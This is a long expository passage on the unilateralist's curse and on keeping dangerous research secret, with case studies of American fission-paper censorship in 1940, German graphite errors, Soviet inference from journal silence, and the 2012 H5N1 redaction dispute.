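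Historical examples are harder to establish than the mathematics. Bostrom and colleagues cite Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who noticed in 1939 that fission released extra neutrons. He resolved to tell nobody, then confided in colleagues when war broke out because he feared a German bomb. Thomson had already alerted the British government in April, before the war, so Bostrom and colleagues overstate Rotblat's role when they write that he triggered the British bomb project on his own. They also cite *The Progressive*, an American magazine whose staff worked out the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb in the late 1970s and published it. Only four governments are thought to have known the mechanism, and the staff worked for none of them, so the case involved rediscovery as well as a unilateral decision to publish.

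More recently, one team of researchers synthesised horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus. Gregory Lewis (2018), in *Horsepox synthesis*, asked whether this was a case of the unilateralist's curse. We can't be sure without knowing how many other teams could have done the work but decided against it, and teams seldom leave a record of such decisions.

### Ways to correct for it

Bostrom and colleagues propose a principle of conformity. Under this principle, someone acting for the common good who could take or block a step alone should become less likely to do so, by the amount expected to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to follow it.

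The holders can share their evidence and reasoning before anyone decides. *Group size and common value public goods* gives some experimental support for this. Communication helped groups make better choices, and it helped larger groups more, even though people misreported what they knew somewhat more often. Sharing is harder with a secret, because the holders may not know who the others are, and telling people about a dangerous result to discuss it is a form of disclosure.

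A holder who cannot talk to the others can still take their likely estimates into account. Its decision matters only if nobody else publishes, in which case the others probably have lower estimates. The holder should therefore judge the value of publishing on the assumption that its own estimate is the highest. Bostrom and colleagues calculate the thresholds for a case in which true values are normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. If there are two holders, each should publish only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and if there are four, the threshold rises to about 1.

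With four holders and a result worth −1, the higher threshold cuts the chance that somebody wrongly publishes it from about 50 per cent to 9 per cent. If the result is worth +1, the threshold also lowers the chance that somebody publishes it, from nearly 100 per cent to 94 per cent.

The third way is for holders to keep their own opinions but let the group decide what to do. They might follow existing laws or customs, hold a majority vote, or, if they cannot communicate, act only if they think a majority would approve. Even an arbitrary rule, such as letting the tallest person decide, would remove the bias, though few people would accept it. American microbiologists let the group decide in 1974, when they agreed to pause recombinant DNA research until they could discuss its safety. The pause held until their conference at Asilomar in February 1975.

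Under the assumptions of the five-holder example, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Chance of publishing a result worth −1 |
|---|---|
| Each holder acts on its own estimate | 58 per cent |
| One holder, chosen in advance, decides for all | 16 per cent |
| The holders take a majority vote | 3 per cent |
| The holders pool their estimates and act on the average | 1 per cent |

A vote raises the question of who should take part. If only those able to publish may vote, the vote excludes people who could have obtained the result but chose not to because they thought it dangerous. This biases the vote towards publication. But outsiders cannot judge a secret properly without learning it, as a note in *The Unilateralist's Curse* (Bostrom, Sandberg and Douglas, 2013), an earlier version of the paper, points out. Another problem is that if one member intends to publish however the vote goes,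 the vote binds only the others.

Groups can also make it harder for one person's mistake to cause a failure. *Digital minds advocacy and the unilateralist's curse*, an essay about groups that campaign for the welfare of AI systems, considers a step that any two actors can take together but none can take alone. Under that condition, ten holders who each had a 5 per cent chance of making the mistake would fail as a group about 9 per cent of the time instead of 40. A gatekeeper has a similar effect if publication needs both a willing author and a willing editor, provided the author has no other outlet.

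### Objections to the curse and its remedies

The curse depends on holders acting directly on their own estimates. *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, accepts the original mathematics but objects that people often apply it to well-meaning actors in general. A rational holder would notice that its decision matters only when the others are silent, and would hesitate. But if every holder stayed silent for this reason, whatever it privately thought, their silence would reveal nothing about their views, and each would have reason to trust its own judgement again. The essay's solution is for holders who favour publishing to do so only some of the time, at random.

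The essay gives an example with fifteen holders who are each right 75 per cent of the time, where wrongly publishing is as bad as wrongly staying silent. It is then rational for each holder to publish only about 15 per cent of the time when it thinks publication is good. If the paper is harmful, the group publishes it about 43 per cent of the time, compared with 99 per cent if all the holders follow their own judgement. If the paper is good, the group fails to publish it 18 per cent of the time. A majority vote would be wrong less than 2 per cent of the time.

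Holders can also share errors. If half the variance in each holder's error comes from a source common to all five, the 58 per cent in the earlier example falls to about 41 per cent, or to 16 per cent if they share the whole error. Shared error weakens the curse, but also the remedies. Five people who took their opinion from the same expert add little to one another's evidence, so a vote among them is barely better than asking one. A reader commenting on *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another LessWrong essay, makes the point that a majority following one guru can look like a broad consensus, while a dissenting minority may have reached its view by many independent routes.

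The essay objects that deference suppresses people who are right, and Bostrom and colleagues concede much of this. In the 2013 version, they call it embarrassing that their principle seems to imply that Galileo should have obeyed the Church. The 2016 paper discusses Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War. Most of his colleagues with access to the documents presumably opposed a leak, so a vote among them would have stopped him, though a vote that included the public might not have.

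They reply that people may remember successful mavericks better than harmful ones. They also think past societies may have been so conformist that the curse pushed them closer to the right amount of independent action. If so, whether a field should correct for the curse now depends on how conformist it still is. They suspect that modern science has little conformism left to offset the curse, because it rewards originality and being first.

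*The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for special caution, but argues that the harms are widely understood and that well-meaning individuals are at most a minor factor. Fermi and Szilard's disagreement counts against this, since both meant well and had the same evidence.

In *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, Armstrong (2016) accepts the theory but thinks institutions often manage the problem already. A researcher who finds a promising malaria drug with possible side effects should usually pass it on, because later trials exist to catch the dangers. He expects the curse to matter most for rare disasters, badly regulated areas and new technologies, and he puts future AI in all three groups. His drug example also suggests why publication is a hard case, since people can use a published result without any such trials.

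The curse also applies to people who can block something good. If publication is worth +1 and needs the consent of all five holders, the chance that at least one wrongly refuses is again 58 per cent. Bostrom and colleagues give the veto in the United Nations Security Council as an example, though they note that some vetoes reflect national interest. A pact that requires unanimous agreement before anyone may publish will therefore tend to keep harmless results secret for too long. If a good pact needs every laboratory to join, a single laboratory that misjudges its value can also block the pact itself.

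### What people do in experiments

In *It Only Takes One*, Lewis, Allen and colleagues (2024) tested whether people correct for the unilateralist's curse. They ran eight experiments with 1,518 participants and three supplementary studies with another 847. Some presented scenarios to elected policymakers, doctors, AI researchers, and lawyers and judges, and others had laypeople play games. In every case, those who could act had the same goal but different information.

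Participants often acted when their own information made action look only slightly better than the alternative, even though others might know more. But they disliked being solely responsible for a bad outcome, which sometimes stopped them from acting even when it seemed good to do so. The first tendency was usually stronger, so people acted alone too often. Fear of responsibility made this less common when only a few people could act and they knew that the stakes were high.

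One of the games used two boxes, one of which held a prize. The group opened box A unless at least one member chose box B. Each member saw a private clue with a stated reliability between 51 and 100 per cent, so the question was how reliable a clue for B had to be before a member acted on it. Kunal Baldava, in *Unilateralist*, a computer simulation of the game, approximates the answers from the published data:

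| Group size | Average threshold people used (one-cent prize) | Best threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76 per cent | 75 per cent |
| 10 | 76 per cent | 90 per cent |
| 40 | 77 per cent | 96 per cent |

These are one programmer's fitted curves, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the pattern is clear enough. People were about as careful as they should have been in a group of three, and hardly more careful in a group of forty. A prize of a dollar instead of a cent raised their threshold by about four points, which would make a group of three slightly too cautious.

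Older work on the winner's curse points to the same difficulty. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) compares several theories with data from a 1994 experiment by Holt and Sherman, in which buyers bid for a company whose value only the seller knew. A simulated seller accepted any bid at or above that value, so acceptance was a sign that the company might be worth less than the buyer had assumed. In one version of the game, a rational buyer would bid 3.00, and a buyer who ignored this sign would bid 3.56. Actual bids were even higher. In another version, the same oversight made buyers bid too little, so greed does not explain the results. The buyers seem to have overlooked what the seller's acceptance would reveal. A holder makes the same mistake if it ignores what the other holders' silence implies.

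A scientist gives up nothing by answering a hypothetical scenario. Lewis and colleagues' experiments therefore show how people judge a risk when others could also act, but not whether they would give up a discovery or product of their own.

### Holders with something to gain

Scientists want credit and companies want customers, so a holder may publish even if it agrees that secrecy would be better for everyone. Suppose a holder gains *H* if all the holders withhold, *F* if it publishes now, and *S* if it withholds and another holder publishes first. Let *q* be its confidence that all the others will withhold. Withholding is worth *qH* + (1 − *q*)*S* on average, which exceeds *F* only if *q* is greater than (*F* − *S*)/(*H* − *S*).

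If *H* = 10, *F* = 7 and *S* = 0, the holder prefers joint silence to publication, but it withholds only if it is more than 70 per cent sure that all the others will too. If there are five others and each is 90 per cent likely to stay silent, the chance that all five do is only 59 per cent, so the holder publishes. If the other five make the same calculation, everyone publishes and gets 7 instead of 10. For the holder to withhold, each of the five would have to be about 93 per cent likely to stay silent.

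Game theorists call this an assurance problem. Everyone would rather keep the pact, and will keep it if they trust the others enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a holder does better by publishing even if it is certain that the others will stay silent. In the numbers above, this happens when *F* is greater than *H*:

| Situation | *H* | *F* | *S* | Confidence needed to withhold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
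| Starting case | 10 | 7 | 0 | 70 per cent |
| A scooped holder still gets some credit | 10 | 7 | 4 | 50 per cent |
| Publishing brings a penalty of 2 | 10 | 5 | 0 | 50 per cent |
| Publishing pays better than joint silence | 10 | 12 | 0 | No level is enough |

In an assurance problem, better information can be enough to prevent publication. The organisers can name those who have joined, let members check on each other, or ask each holder for a promise that takes effect only when all the others have made it. Joliot's doubts about whether others would comply were an assurance problem. In a prisoner's dilemma, such reassurance fails because the holder publishes even when it believes the others will comply. Somebody has to change the holder's incentives, by penalising publication or paying for silence.

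Changing the payoffs may still leave a problem of trust. Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, studied proposals to tie cooperation on problems such as climate change to cooperation on trade, where countries gain less from free riding. They found that the link at best creates a coordination game, in which each country's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do. If a penalty for disclosure turned secrecy from a prisoner's dilemma into a similar coordination game, the holders would still need to trust one another.

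This confidence is harder to achieve in larger groups. Di Girolamo (2015) used a ten-round game in which everyone's reward depended on the lowest effort by any member, much as a secret depends on its least reliable holder. Groups of three coordinated more easily than groups of six. Martinez-Martinez and Normann found that cooperation also falls as the number of players rises in prisoner's dilemma experiments, which they attribute to greater uncertainty about what the others will do. This suggests that some people would cooperate even against their narrow interest if they were sure everyone else would, so reassurance may help more than the simple theory of the dilemma implies.

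### Rediscovery by outsiders

The risk of rediscovery also grows quickly with the number of outside groups working on the problem. Suppose there are six, and each would take three years on average to solve it. If each group's chance of success is constant over time and independent of the others, the six together average two discoveries a year. The first is then expected after six months, and the secret has only a 14 per cent chance of lasting a full year.

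The expected wait for the first success depends on the assumption of a constant rate, which allows a group to succeed in its first week. That is unrealistic if the work requires building equipment. If each group's time is instead equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and six years, the average is still three years, but the expected wait is about ten months. If every group needs exactly three years, nobody succeeds before then. Better tools can shorten the wait, and measured lags between AI models give a more direct estimate for AI.

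Rediscovery also gives holders less reason to stay loyal, since outsiders can scoop them too. In the assurance example, suppose that the five other holders are each 90 per cent reliable over three months. Under the constant-rate assumption, there is a 61 per cent chance that none of the six outside groups succeeds in that time. The holder's chance of not being scooped then falls from 59 to 36 per cent, far below the 70 per cent it needs.

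The organisers of a pact can reduce this danger by inviting the outsiders to join, though each new member is another possible defector. Suppose ten holders each have a 5 per cent chance of publishing in any year, and the six outside groups are at work as before. The secret then lasts a little under five months on average. If three of the outside groups join and are as reliable as the other members, it lasts about seven months, and if all six join it lasts over a year. A larger pact is therefore safer when the new members would soon have found the result themselves. But the organisers cannot invite a group without hinting that there is something to find, and a group that declines can then look for it.

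## How journal editors kept fission papers back from 1940

By the summer of 1940, American physicists were withholding from publication almost everything they learned about fission, although no law required it and their 1939 attempt to do so had collapsed within weeks.

When war began in September 1939, scientists in France, Germany and Britain stopped publishing on fission and anything else of even remote military interest, according to Weart. American and Soviet physicists kept publishing. On 1 September, the day Germany invaded Poland, the *Physical Review* printed a 25-page paper by Bohr and the American John Wheeler on the theory of fission. By early October, physicists around the world had published almost a hundred articles on the subject, according to the National Academies' *The Academy in World War II*.

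Szilard hoped that the American government would step in. He raised secrecy with Lyman Briggs, the director of the National Bureau of Standards, who led the uranium committee that had grown out of Einstein's letter. Szilard wrote that a physicist who had not yet made a name should get some compensation for giving up publication, perhaps an addition to his university salary from a special fund. The 1939 scheme had offered authors no such compensation. Weart thinks Szilard was answering objections from younger men at Columbia.

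Briggs's committee did very little. It met on 27 April 1940 (28 April in the official history, *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*), and Szilard got only one response on secrecy. Admiral Harold Bowen, attending as an observer, suggested that the uranium scientists get together and impose on themselves whatever censorship they thought necessary.

### Papers withheld one at a time

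Szilard had already begun withholding his own work. In February 1940 he finished a paper with detailed calculations for a nuclear reactor, in which he concluded that there was a strong possibility of making one work. He sent it to the *Physical Review* and asked the journal not to print it until further notice. In late April he persuaded Herbert Anderson to hold back his doctoral thesis on how uranium absorbs neutrons, although it was already in proof.

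Anderson and Fermi had meanwhile measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons, using about four tons of graphite. Absorption was very low, which made graphite a promising moderator. When Szilard suggested keeping the result secret, Fermi lost his temper and called the idea absurd. But Pegram, who had let the Columbia papers go to print in 1939, this time asked Fermi not to publish.

In late May Louis Turner, a physicist at Princeton, sent Szilard a copy of a letter he had written to the *Physical Review*. Turner argued that a reactor would turn uranium-238 into a new element that could undergo fission. The element was plutonium, and Turner had unknowingly described the easiest route to a bomb. He thought the speculation was probably too wild to do any harm. Szilard answered that his own paper was secret, which gave the impression that an official effort to withhold papers was under way. Turner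 then asked the journal to delay his letter.

All four papers stayed out of print because Szilard happened to know about them. He had written one himself, two came from colleagues at Columbia, and Turner had asked him about the fourth. An author outside this circle could easily publish without hearing from him.

### The Berkeley letter and Breit's committee

On 15 June, the *Physical Review* printed a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley. They had bombarded uranium with neutrons and produced element 93, neptunium, the first step in the process Turner had predicted. Weart says they had simply not connected their work on elements heavier than uranium with the fission problem. They were defectors, but an appeal to conscience would not have stopped them unless someone had first explained why the result was dangerous.

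Scientists as far away as Britain protested, which helped Gregory Breit, a University of Wisconsin physicist trying to organise censorship. Szilard and Wigner had convinced him of the need for it in long conversations. Breit, recently elected to the National Academy of Sciences, proposed censorship at a meeting of its National Research Council. The Smyth Report dates his proposal to April, and Weart dates it to around the beginning of June. Both dates are before the Berkeley letter appeared, so the letter probably won him support but cannot have given him the idea.

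Breit described the meeting to Weart in an interview, the American Institute of Physics' *Gregory Breit* (1975). Some attendees were sceptical, including the physicist Lee DuBridge, who later admitted to Breit that he had been wrong. The meeting set up a committee on publications, and Breit led its subcommittee on uranium, which he named after isotopes to avoid mentioning uranium. He left Szilard out because of prejudice against him. Szilard still had some part in the effort, since the American Institute of Physics lists him among the correspondents in Breit and Tate's surviving letters on the restrictions.

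Breit wrote to the journal editors on his own initiative. The procedure worked as follows:

1. An editor who doubted whether a paper should appear sent it to Breit, either directly or through Luther Eisenhart, the Princeton mathematician who chaired the parent committee.
2. Breit usually posted copies to the other members of his subcommittee: Briggs, Pegram, Wigner, the physicist Jesse Beams and the chemist Harold Urey.
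3. The members judged whether publication was safe, and Breit told the editor the result.
4. The journal printed a harmless paper. If the subcommittee thought a paper sensitive, the journal held it and only a limited number of researchers could read it.
5. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit.

Weart says Breit had imposed total censorship on American fission research within a few weeks. The parent committee covered every field of possible military interest, and within a year it had 237 journals cooperating, according to the National Academies. The Smyth Report calls the arrangement purely voluntary and congratulates the country's scientists on their complete cooperation.

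At least one group got the credit that Breit had promised. Glenn Seaborg, McMillan and two colleagues at Berkeley made plutonium in the winter of 1940–41. Bernstein recounts in *Secrets* that they submitted two letters, which did not appear until after the war. One of them, *Radioactive Element 94 from deuterons on uranium* (Seaborg, McMillan and colleagues, 1946), appeared in April 1946 with a note that it had been received on 28 January 1941 and "voluntarily withheld from publication until the end of the war". Seaborg and McMillan shared the 1951 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. McMillan, who had published the neptunium letter in June 1940, withheld a more dangerous result seven months later.

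Nearly all the people who judged the papers were also advising the government on which uranium research to fund, so Weart goes too far when he writes that physicists ran the procedure with no government participation. Briggs directed a government bureau and chaired the government's uranium committee. In June 1940 Roosevelt placed that committee under the new National Defense Research Committee, and the uranium committee's members then included Breit, Briggs, Pegram, Urey and Beams. Wigner was the only member of Breit's subcommittee who did not also sit on the uranium committee, and Breit often consulted him on its business. The censorship was still voluntary, because nobody could punish an author or editor who ignored it.

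The arrangement also had to work without much help for only a short time, because physicists wrote fewer papers that an editor might have to refer as they moved into war research. The number of such papers soon fell almost to nothing.

### What had changed since 1939

| | Spring 1939 | Summer 1940 |
|---|---|---|
| War | Europe was at peace | Germany was defeating France |
| Gatekeeper | Authors asked journals to delay their own papers | Editors sent doubtful papers to a committee |
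| Credit | A journal recorded when it received a paper | The same, with later publication and public thanks |
| Sponsors | Two refugees, as far as Paris knew | A committee under the National Academy |
| Countries to persuade | America, Britain, France and Denmark | America |

The war made physicists more willing to hold back their papers. Badash and colleagues find that in 1939 most nuclear physicists thought a weapon, if ever built, would be the work of the next generation. By April 1940 they had heard that a large part of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute in Berlin was now devoted to uranium. Lawrence told Breit that he would have opposed a plan to withhold papers six months earlier, but that "we are in many respects essentially on a war basis". But war alone did not stop publication, since the Berkeley letter appeared in print nine months after fighting began in Europe.

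Breit relied on journal editors, who could stop a paper because publication normally went through them. Tate, the editor of the *Physical Review*, had also known about the 1939 plan, but at that time the journal delayed papers only when their authors asked. Under the new procedure, an editor could refer a paper to a committee even if its authors saw no danger in it, as McMillan and Abelson had seen none in theirs. The procedure also replaced many authors' separate judgements with the committee's single judgement, which is a remedy for the unilateralist's curse.

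The pact covered fewer countries, and the editors' control was more effective because American authors had fewer foreign rivals who might publish first. By the summer of 1940, British scientists were withholding their own work, and members of the Paris group had fled to England. Because of the war, Joliot's condition that every capable laboratory take part was nearly met, since German laboratories were also withholding their results, though for their own reasons.

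The promise of credit had changed least, and it had not been enough for Joliot. Money may have mattered more. Breit's procedure did not include Szilard's special fund for young physicists, but the government advisers who recommended research contracts could read the secret papers, so physicists could now hope for funding to continue work they had not published. Columbia received $40,000 under a contract that took effect in November 1940, and a year later the government had approved sixteen uranium projects worth about $300,000.

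Breit was also a more persuasive sponsor than Szilard. He could write to editors as chairman of a National Research Council subcommittee whose members included Urey, a Nobel laureate. It is hard to say how much this mattered, because so much else changed at the same time. The war and the editors' role seem to have been the most important changes. Leading physicists accepted censorship because of the war, and editors could apply it to authors who had not been persuaded.

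### Did the carbon secret mislead Germany?

Weart writes that if Fermi and Anderson had published their carbon measurement, they might conceivably have changed the course of the war. German physicists wrongly concluded from their own experiments that carbon absorbs too many neutrons, so they abandoned it as a moderator in favour of heavy water, but never obtained enough. *Piles of piles* (2020), a comparison of wartime reactor programmes, also attributes the switch to an error by Walther Bothe, a physicist at Heidelberg. It adds that the Germans then depended on heavy water from Norway, where Allied bombers and commandos repeatedly disrupted the supply.

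Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024), in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*, reject this account. They translated German wartime reports and used a computer simulation to check Bothe's experiment of January 1941. Bothe and Peter Jensen had put a neutron source inside a sphere of graphite bricks made by the German company Siemens and measured the diffusion length *L*, which indicates how far neutrons travel before the material absorbs them. Physicists express the likelihood of absorption or scattering as a cross section, σ, in units called barns. If the material has *N* atoms per unit of volume, then:

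σ(absorption) = 1 / (3 × *N*² × σ(scattering) × *L*²)

Bothe measured *L* as about 36 centimetres and assumed a scattering cross section of 4 barns. This gave an absorption cross section of 9.2 millibarns (thousandths of a barn) for the graphite. To find out how much of this came from impurities, he burned some graphite and measured the ash, which accounted for 1.7 millibarns. That left about 7.5 for carbon. The theorist Werner Heisenberg had predicted 3, and Karl-Heinz Höcker, another German physicist, had calculated that neutrons could not multiply if the figure was above 7.8. Bothe allowed for an error of 1 millibarn either way, so the true figure could have been on either side of Höcker's limit, and he concluded that graphite was unsuitable.

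Bothe's calculation contained two errors. The scattering cross section should have been about 4.9 barns, which lowers the graphite's absorption cross section to 7.7 millibarns. Fermi used the same wrong value. The graphite also contained boron, a very strong neutron absorber. Much of the boron escapes as gas when graphite burns, so the ash made the bricks look purer than they were. The absorption cross section of pure carbon is only about 3.2 millibarns. Bothe was therefore wrong about carbon, but Park and colleagues argue that he was right to think the available German graphite impractical. At 7.7 millibarns, it left almost no margin below Höcker's limit.

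The Germans also found the boron without Fermi's help, when Wilhelm Hanle detected it in the Siemens graphite a few months after Bothe's experiment. A German army review of February 1942 acknowledged the impurity but rejected graphite on the grounds that purer carbon was practically impossible to make. Imports of American petroleum coke, the best raw material for pure graphite, had stopped in January 1940, and German steelmakers were very short of coke.

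Fermi's secret figure did not settle the matter for the Americans either. In April 1940 he had obtained 3.0 millibarns, close to the value for pure carbon, but Park and colleagues think this resulted from errors in his method. The true value for the commercial graphite available to him was more than 5. In January 1941 Fermi burned some graphite and, like Bothe, found less absorption in the ash than he expected. Szilard suspected that boron was escaping, but a physicist at the company that had tested the graphite doubted it. Szilard and Fermi kept seriously considering heavy water and beryllium. Graphite became practical only after physicists learned, in the winter of 1941–42, of an unusually pure petroleum coke from Pennsylvania and, with the highest wartime priority, had a manufacturer purify the graphite in hotter furnaces.

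Soviet physicists are another reason to doubt that the number was decisive. Weart includes them among those whom Fermi's result could have redirected. But Ord says they correctly worked out how good a moderator graphite was and published this in the *Physical Review* in 1940. They did not pursue a graphite reactor because they considered only uniform mixtures of uranium and moderator, which would have needed enriched uranium. Fermi and Szilard had thought of separating the uranium from the graphite, and Szilard had arrived at a lattice of uranium spheres. If Ord is right, the Germans could have learned the value of graphite from an American journal but apparently missed it.

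Publication might still have helped Germany in a smaller way. If Bothe had seen a low figure from Fermi before his own experiment, he would have had reason to suspect his graphite, and the search for a purer kind could have started earlier. Park and colleagues have little internal evidence about what Siemens could have produced, and a Siemens manager told Heisenberg in 1947 that the company could have supplied a small quantity of purer graphite in 1940. Keeping the figure secret probably denied the Germans a useful clue, but it is much less likely to have denied them a reactor, since they would still have needed tons of boron-free graphite.

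Withholding the figure hurt the Allies too. The British also made a faulty measurement and thought carbon an unlikely choice until the Americans told them about the error. Secrecy can harm allies this way unless there is controlled access, which lets vetted people who need the details get them. The American physicists had Breit's restricted circulation and Briggs's committee, whereas the virologists of 2012 had no such system ready.

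Turner's idea stayed exclusive for an even shorter time. By Ord's account, German scientists worked out the principle of a plutonium bomb in July 1940, about two months after Turner wrote to Szilard, and the British did so in early 1941. The Germans then looked for plutonium but could not find any because they lacked a strong enough neutron source. The German work on the bomb principle came soon after the Berkeley letter, so the letter might have helped, but Ord thinks the countries that could have benefited from it did not notice it at the time. Soviet scientists used it only in 1943, after spies had told them about plutonium. Breit's committee could keep back only papers that had not yet been published.

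### What the silence gave away

In 1942 Georgy Flerov, a physicist serving as a lieutenant in the Red Army, came across recent foreign journals and noticed that they no longer carried articles on nuclear subjects. Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, a short biographical article, says he concluded that Western scientists were working secretly on nuclear weapons and wrote to Stalin to recommend that Soviet research resume.

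The inference was correct, and anyone with access to the journals could have made it. The American censorship was itself public. TIME reported that the National Academy had announced "voluntary censorship" of scientific publications, and that the *Physical Review* had so little to print that it came out once a month instead of twice.

It is harder to show that Flerov's letter started the Soviet bomb project. Högselius and Klüppelberg write in *Bomb geographies* that Soviet intelligence learned of large British and American efforts shortly after Germany invaded in June 1941, before Flerov wrote his letter. The Wilson Center, an American research institute, says that scientists and intelligence reports both prompted Stalin to start a small weapons programme in late 1942 and early 1943. Flerov was one of those scientists, but the government also had evidence from its spies, who could provide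 technical details that no one could infer from missing articles.

Other accounts date the Soviet suspicion to 1940, when Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak published their discovery that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and no American replied in print. According to Ptak, a bookseller who writes about the history of science, the claim that this silence helped convince the Soviets comes from Igor Golovin, an associate of Kurchatov, whose remark the American physicist Herbert York later published. This is a secondhand recollection, and the conclusion would have been premature. In 1940 the Americans were withholding papers mainly because they feared a German bomb. Their own effort was still small, and by February the army and navy had provided only $6,000 for materials.

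Readers can learn from a field's silence if they know how much it normally publishes. Suppose American laboratories publish four fission papers a month on average, at random intervals. The chance of seeing none in a given month is about 2 per cent, and the chance of seeing none for three months is about 6 in a million. A reader who finds three empty months can be almost certain that something has changed.

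But a reader can't tell from the gap alone why physicists stopped publishing. They may be building a bomb, or they may have moved to radar or, like Breit, to fuses. The reader can narrow this down by checking whether other subjects have disappeared too, and whether the missing authors are publishing on anything else. The pattern Flerov noticed was suspicious because fission had been one of the busiest subjects in physics before the war.

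A committee could weaken the signal by approving enough harmless papers to make a field look normal. Breit's committee approved some, but far too few to hide the change. Ord doubts that the Americans could realistically have avoided giving this information away.

Deleting a single detail can also reveal information if readers can compare versions. The first release of the Smyth Report, in August 1945, included a sentence on reactor poisoning, in which fission products absorb neutrons and can stop the chain reaction. The government had meant to keep this secret and deleted the sentence from the second release. Ord recounts that Soviet readers compared the two versions line by line and learned from the deletion that the problem was important.

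## How the redaction of the H5N1 papers came to be reversed

In December 2011 the US government asked two journals to leave sensitive details out of two papers on bird flu. It had deleted a sentence from its own Smyth Report in 1945, but these papers belonged to other people, who could refuse. The authors and editors agreed, with reservations. By the end of April 2012 the government had dropped the request, and both papers were in print two months later.

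### What the two groups did

Scientists identified human infections with the H5N1 bird flu virus in Asia in 1997. Such infections are rare, and most known patients caught the virus from birds, but about 60 per cent of known patients died. The virus did not spread easily from person to person, and some scientists thought that if it had not started to in fifteen years, it never would.

Two groups of virologists, led by Ron Fouchier at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin, tested whether H5N1 could change to spread through the air between mammals. Each produced an altered virus that could do so between ferrets. Virologists often use ferrets because flu affects them in some of the same ways as people, but the match is imperfect, so neither group could tell whether its virus would spread among humans or how ill it would make them. A World Health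 Organization (WHO) report, included in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013), noted that the experiments suggested such changes could happen in nature but did not show how likely they were.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both groups. Reviewers examined the proposals at several stages, but never specifically for misuse of the results. Fouchier had thought about misuse, since he sat on the advisory board for a Dutch code of conduct on biosecurity adopted in 2007. In an interview in Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015), Koos van der Bruggen, who helped develop the code, says that Fouchier consulted it and believed his research complied. The code was meant to make scientists think about misuse, and did not tell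 them which experiments were acceptable.

Fouchier announced his results at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and *New Scientist* reported them that month. The groups submitted their papers in October, Fouchier's to *Science* and Kawaoka's to *Nature*, according to NIH's press statement *Meeting of the NSABB to Review Manuscripts on H5N1 Transmissibility Research* (2012).

### The request to leave out the details

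The government sent both manuscripts to the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel of independent experts. In 2005 the board had decided not to recommend withholding details of how scientists re-created the 1918 pandemic flu virus. This time its members unanimously advised that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and results that would let someone repeat the work. The authors received this advice on 1 December and NIH announced it on 20 December. The US health department endorsed the advice and passed it to the authors and editors as a non-binding recommendation.

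The board wanted to warn everyone that H5N1 could adapt to mammals, but to limit who could learn how. NIH therefore said that the government was working on a way to give the redacted details to people with a legitimate need for them. At that point, the redaction was ready but the system for controlled access was not.

Paul Keim, the board's chair, did not expect the details to stay secret. He compared them to the details of nuclear bombs, which had got out, and said he hoped to give vaccine and drug developers a head start. According to CIDRAP News' *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011), he called the advice "a request to postpone" publication and denied it was censorship. Such a postponement resembles the embargoes computer-security researchers use, but the board set no date and no test for when the defences would be ready.

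Fouchier's group disagreed with the advice but "grudgingly agreed" to revise its paper, according to his colleague Albert Osterhaus, and sent *Science* a new version about a week before the announcement. A spokesman for Kawaoka's university said it would work with *Nature* on a manuscript that satisfied the board. He said what Kawaoka had done in the laboratory was already happening in the wild, so people monitoring the virus needed to know which changes to look for.

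The editors attached conditions to redacting the papers. Bruce Alberts of *Science* said his journal's response would depend heavily on whether the government produced a written, transparent plan for giving the omitted information to all responsible scientists who asked for it. Philip Campbell of *Nature* said it was essential for public health that flu researchers could get the full details, and that he was discussing how to arrange this. The two journals could have kept the details out of print for some time, but they had not promised to do so without a system giving researchers controlled access.

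Twenty-two members of the board explained their reasoning in *Science* in January. They feared that someone could use the details to build a virus that would cause a pandemic deadlier than the one in 1918, and they judged that this danger outweighed the benefits of full publication. They also wrote that physicists had faced a similar situation over nuclear weapons in the 1940s. The comparison fits the danger better than it fits the demand for the results. Hardly anyone outside physics needed Fermi's figure for carbon in 1940, whereas health officials in many countries had reason to want the H5N1 data.

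### The research pause and the Geneva meeting

On 20 January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a 60-day pause on experiments to make H5N1 spread more easily among mammals, and on experiments with the viruses that already did. US agencies that conducted or funded such research said they would observe the pause too. The pause did not settle what should happen to the two finished papers, which the journals held back while the discussions continued.

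The WHO called a meeting in Geneva on 16 and 17 February to settle the most urgent questions. The 22 participants included the researchers, other people involved in overseeing or publishing the work, and representatives of countries where H5N1 was circulating. They read the full and redacted versions of both papers under tight security.

The participants agreed that redacting the papers was not viable because the results were urgently needed for public health. From a public health point of view they preferred full publication, but only after the public had been told why the research mattered and should be published, and experts had reviewed the safety and security questions it raised. They also asked the researchers to continue their pause until the authorities had decided under what conditions work could resume. The researchers continued it after the 60 days ran out.

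The WHO had asked the participants, most of them flu researchers, for practical solutions and had told them not to debate the wider social issues. The participants were well placed to judge whether a redacted paper would be useful, but many would have gained from full publication. The *New York Times* argued in March that the dispute needed an independent arbiter, and that the WHO could be one only if it brought in people without institutional interests of their own.

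### Why controlled access was not available

No organisation had a system for sending restricted results to vetted scientists around the world. To create one, governments would have had to agree on who qualified, which body would decide, how to send the information securely and who would be liable for a leak. The Geneva participants did not think anyone could do this quickly. The limited circulation that Breit arranged in 1940 had been simpler because it served a few researchers in one country.

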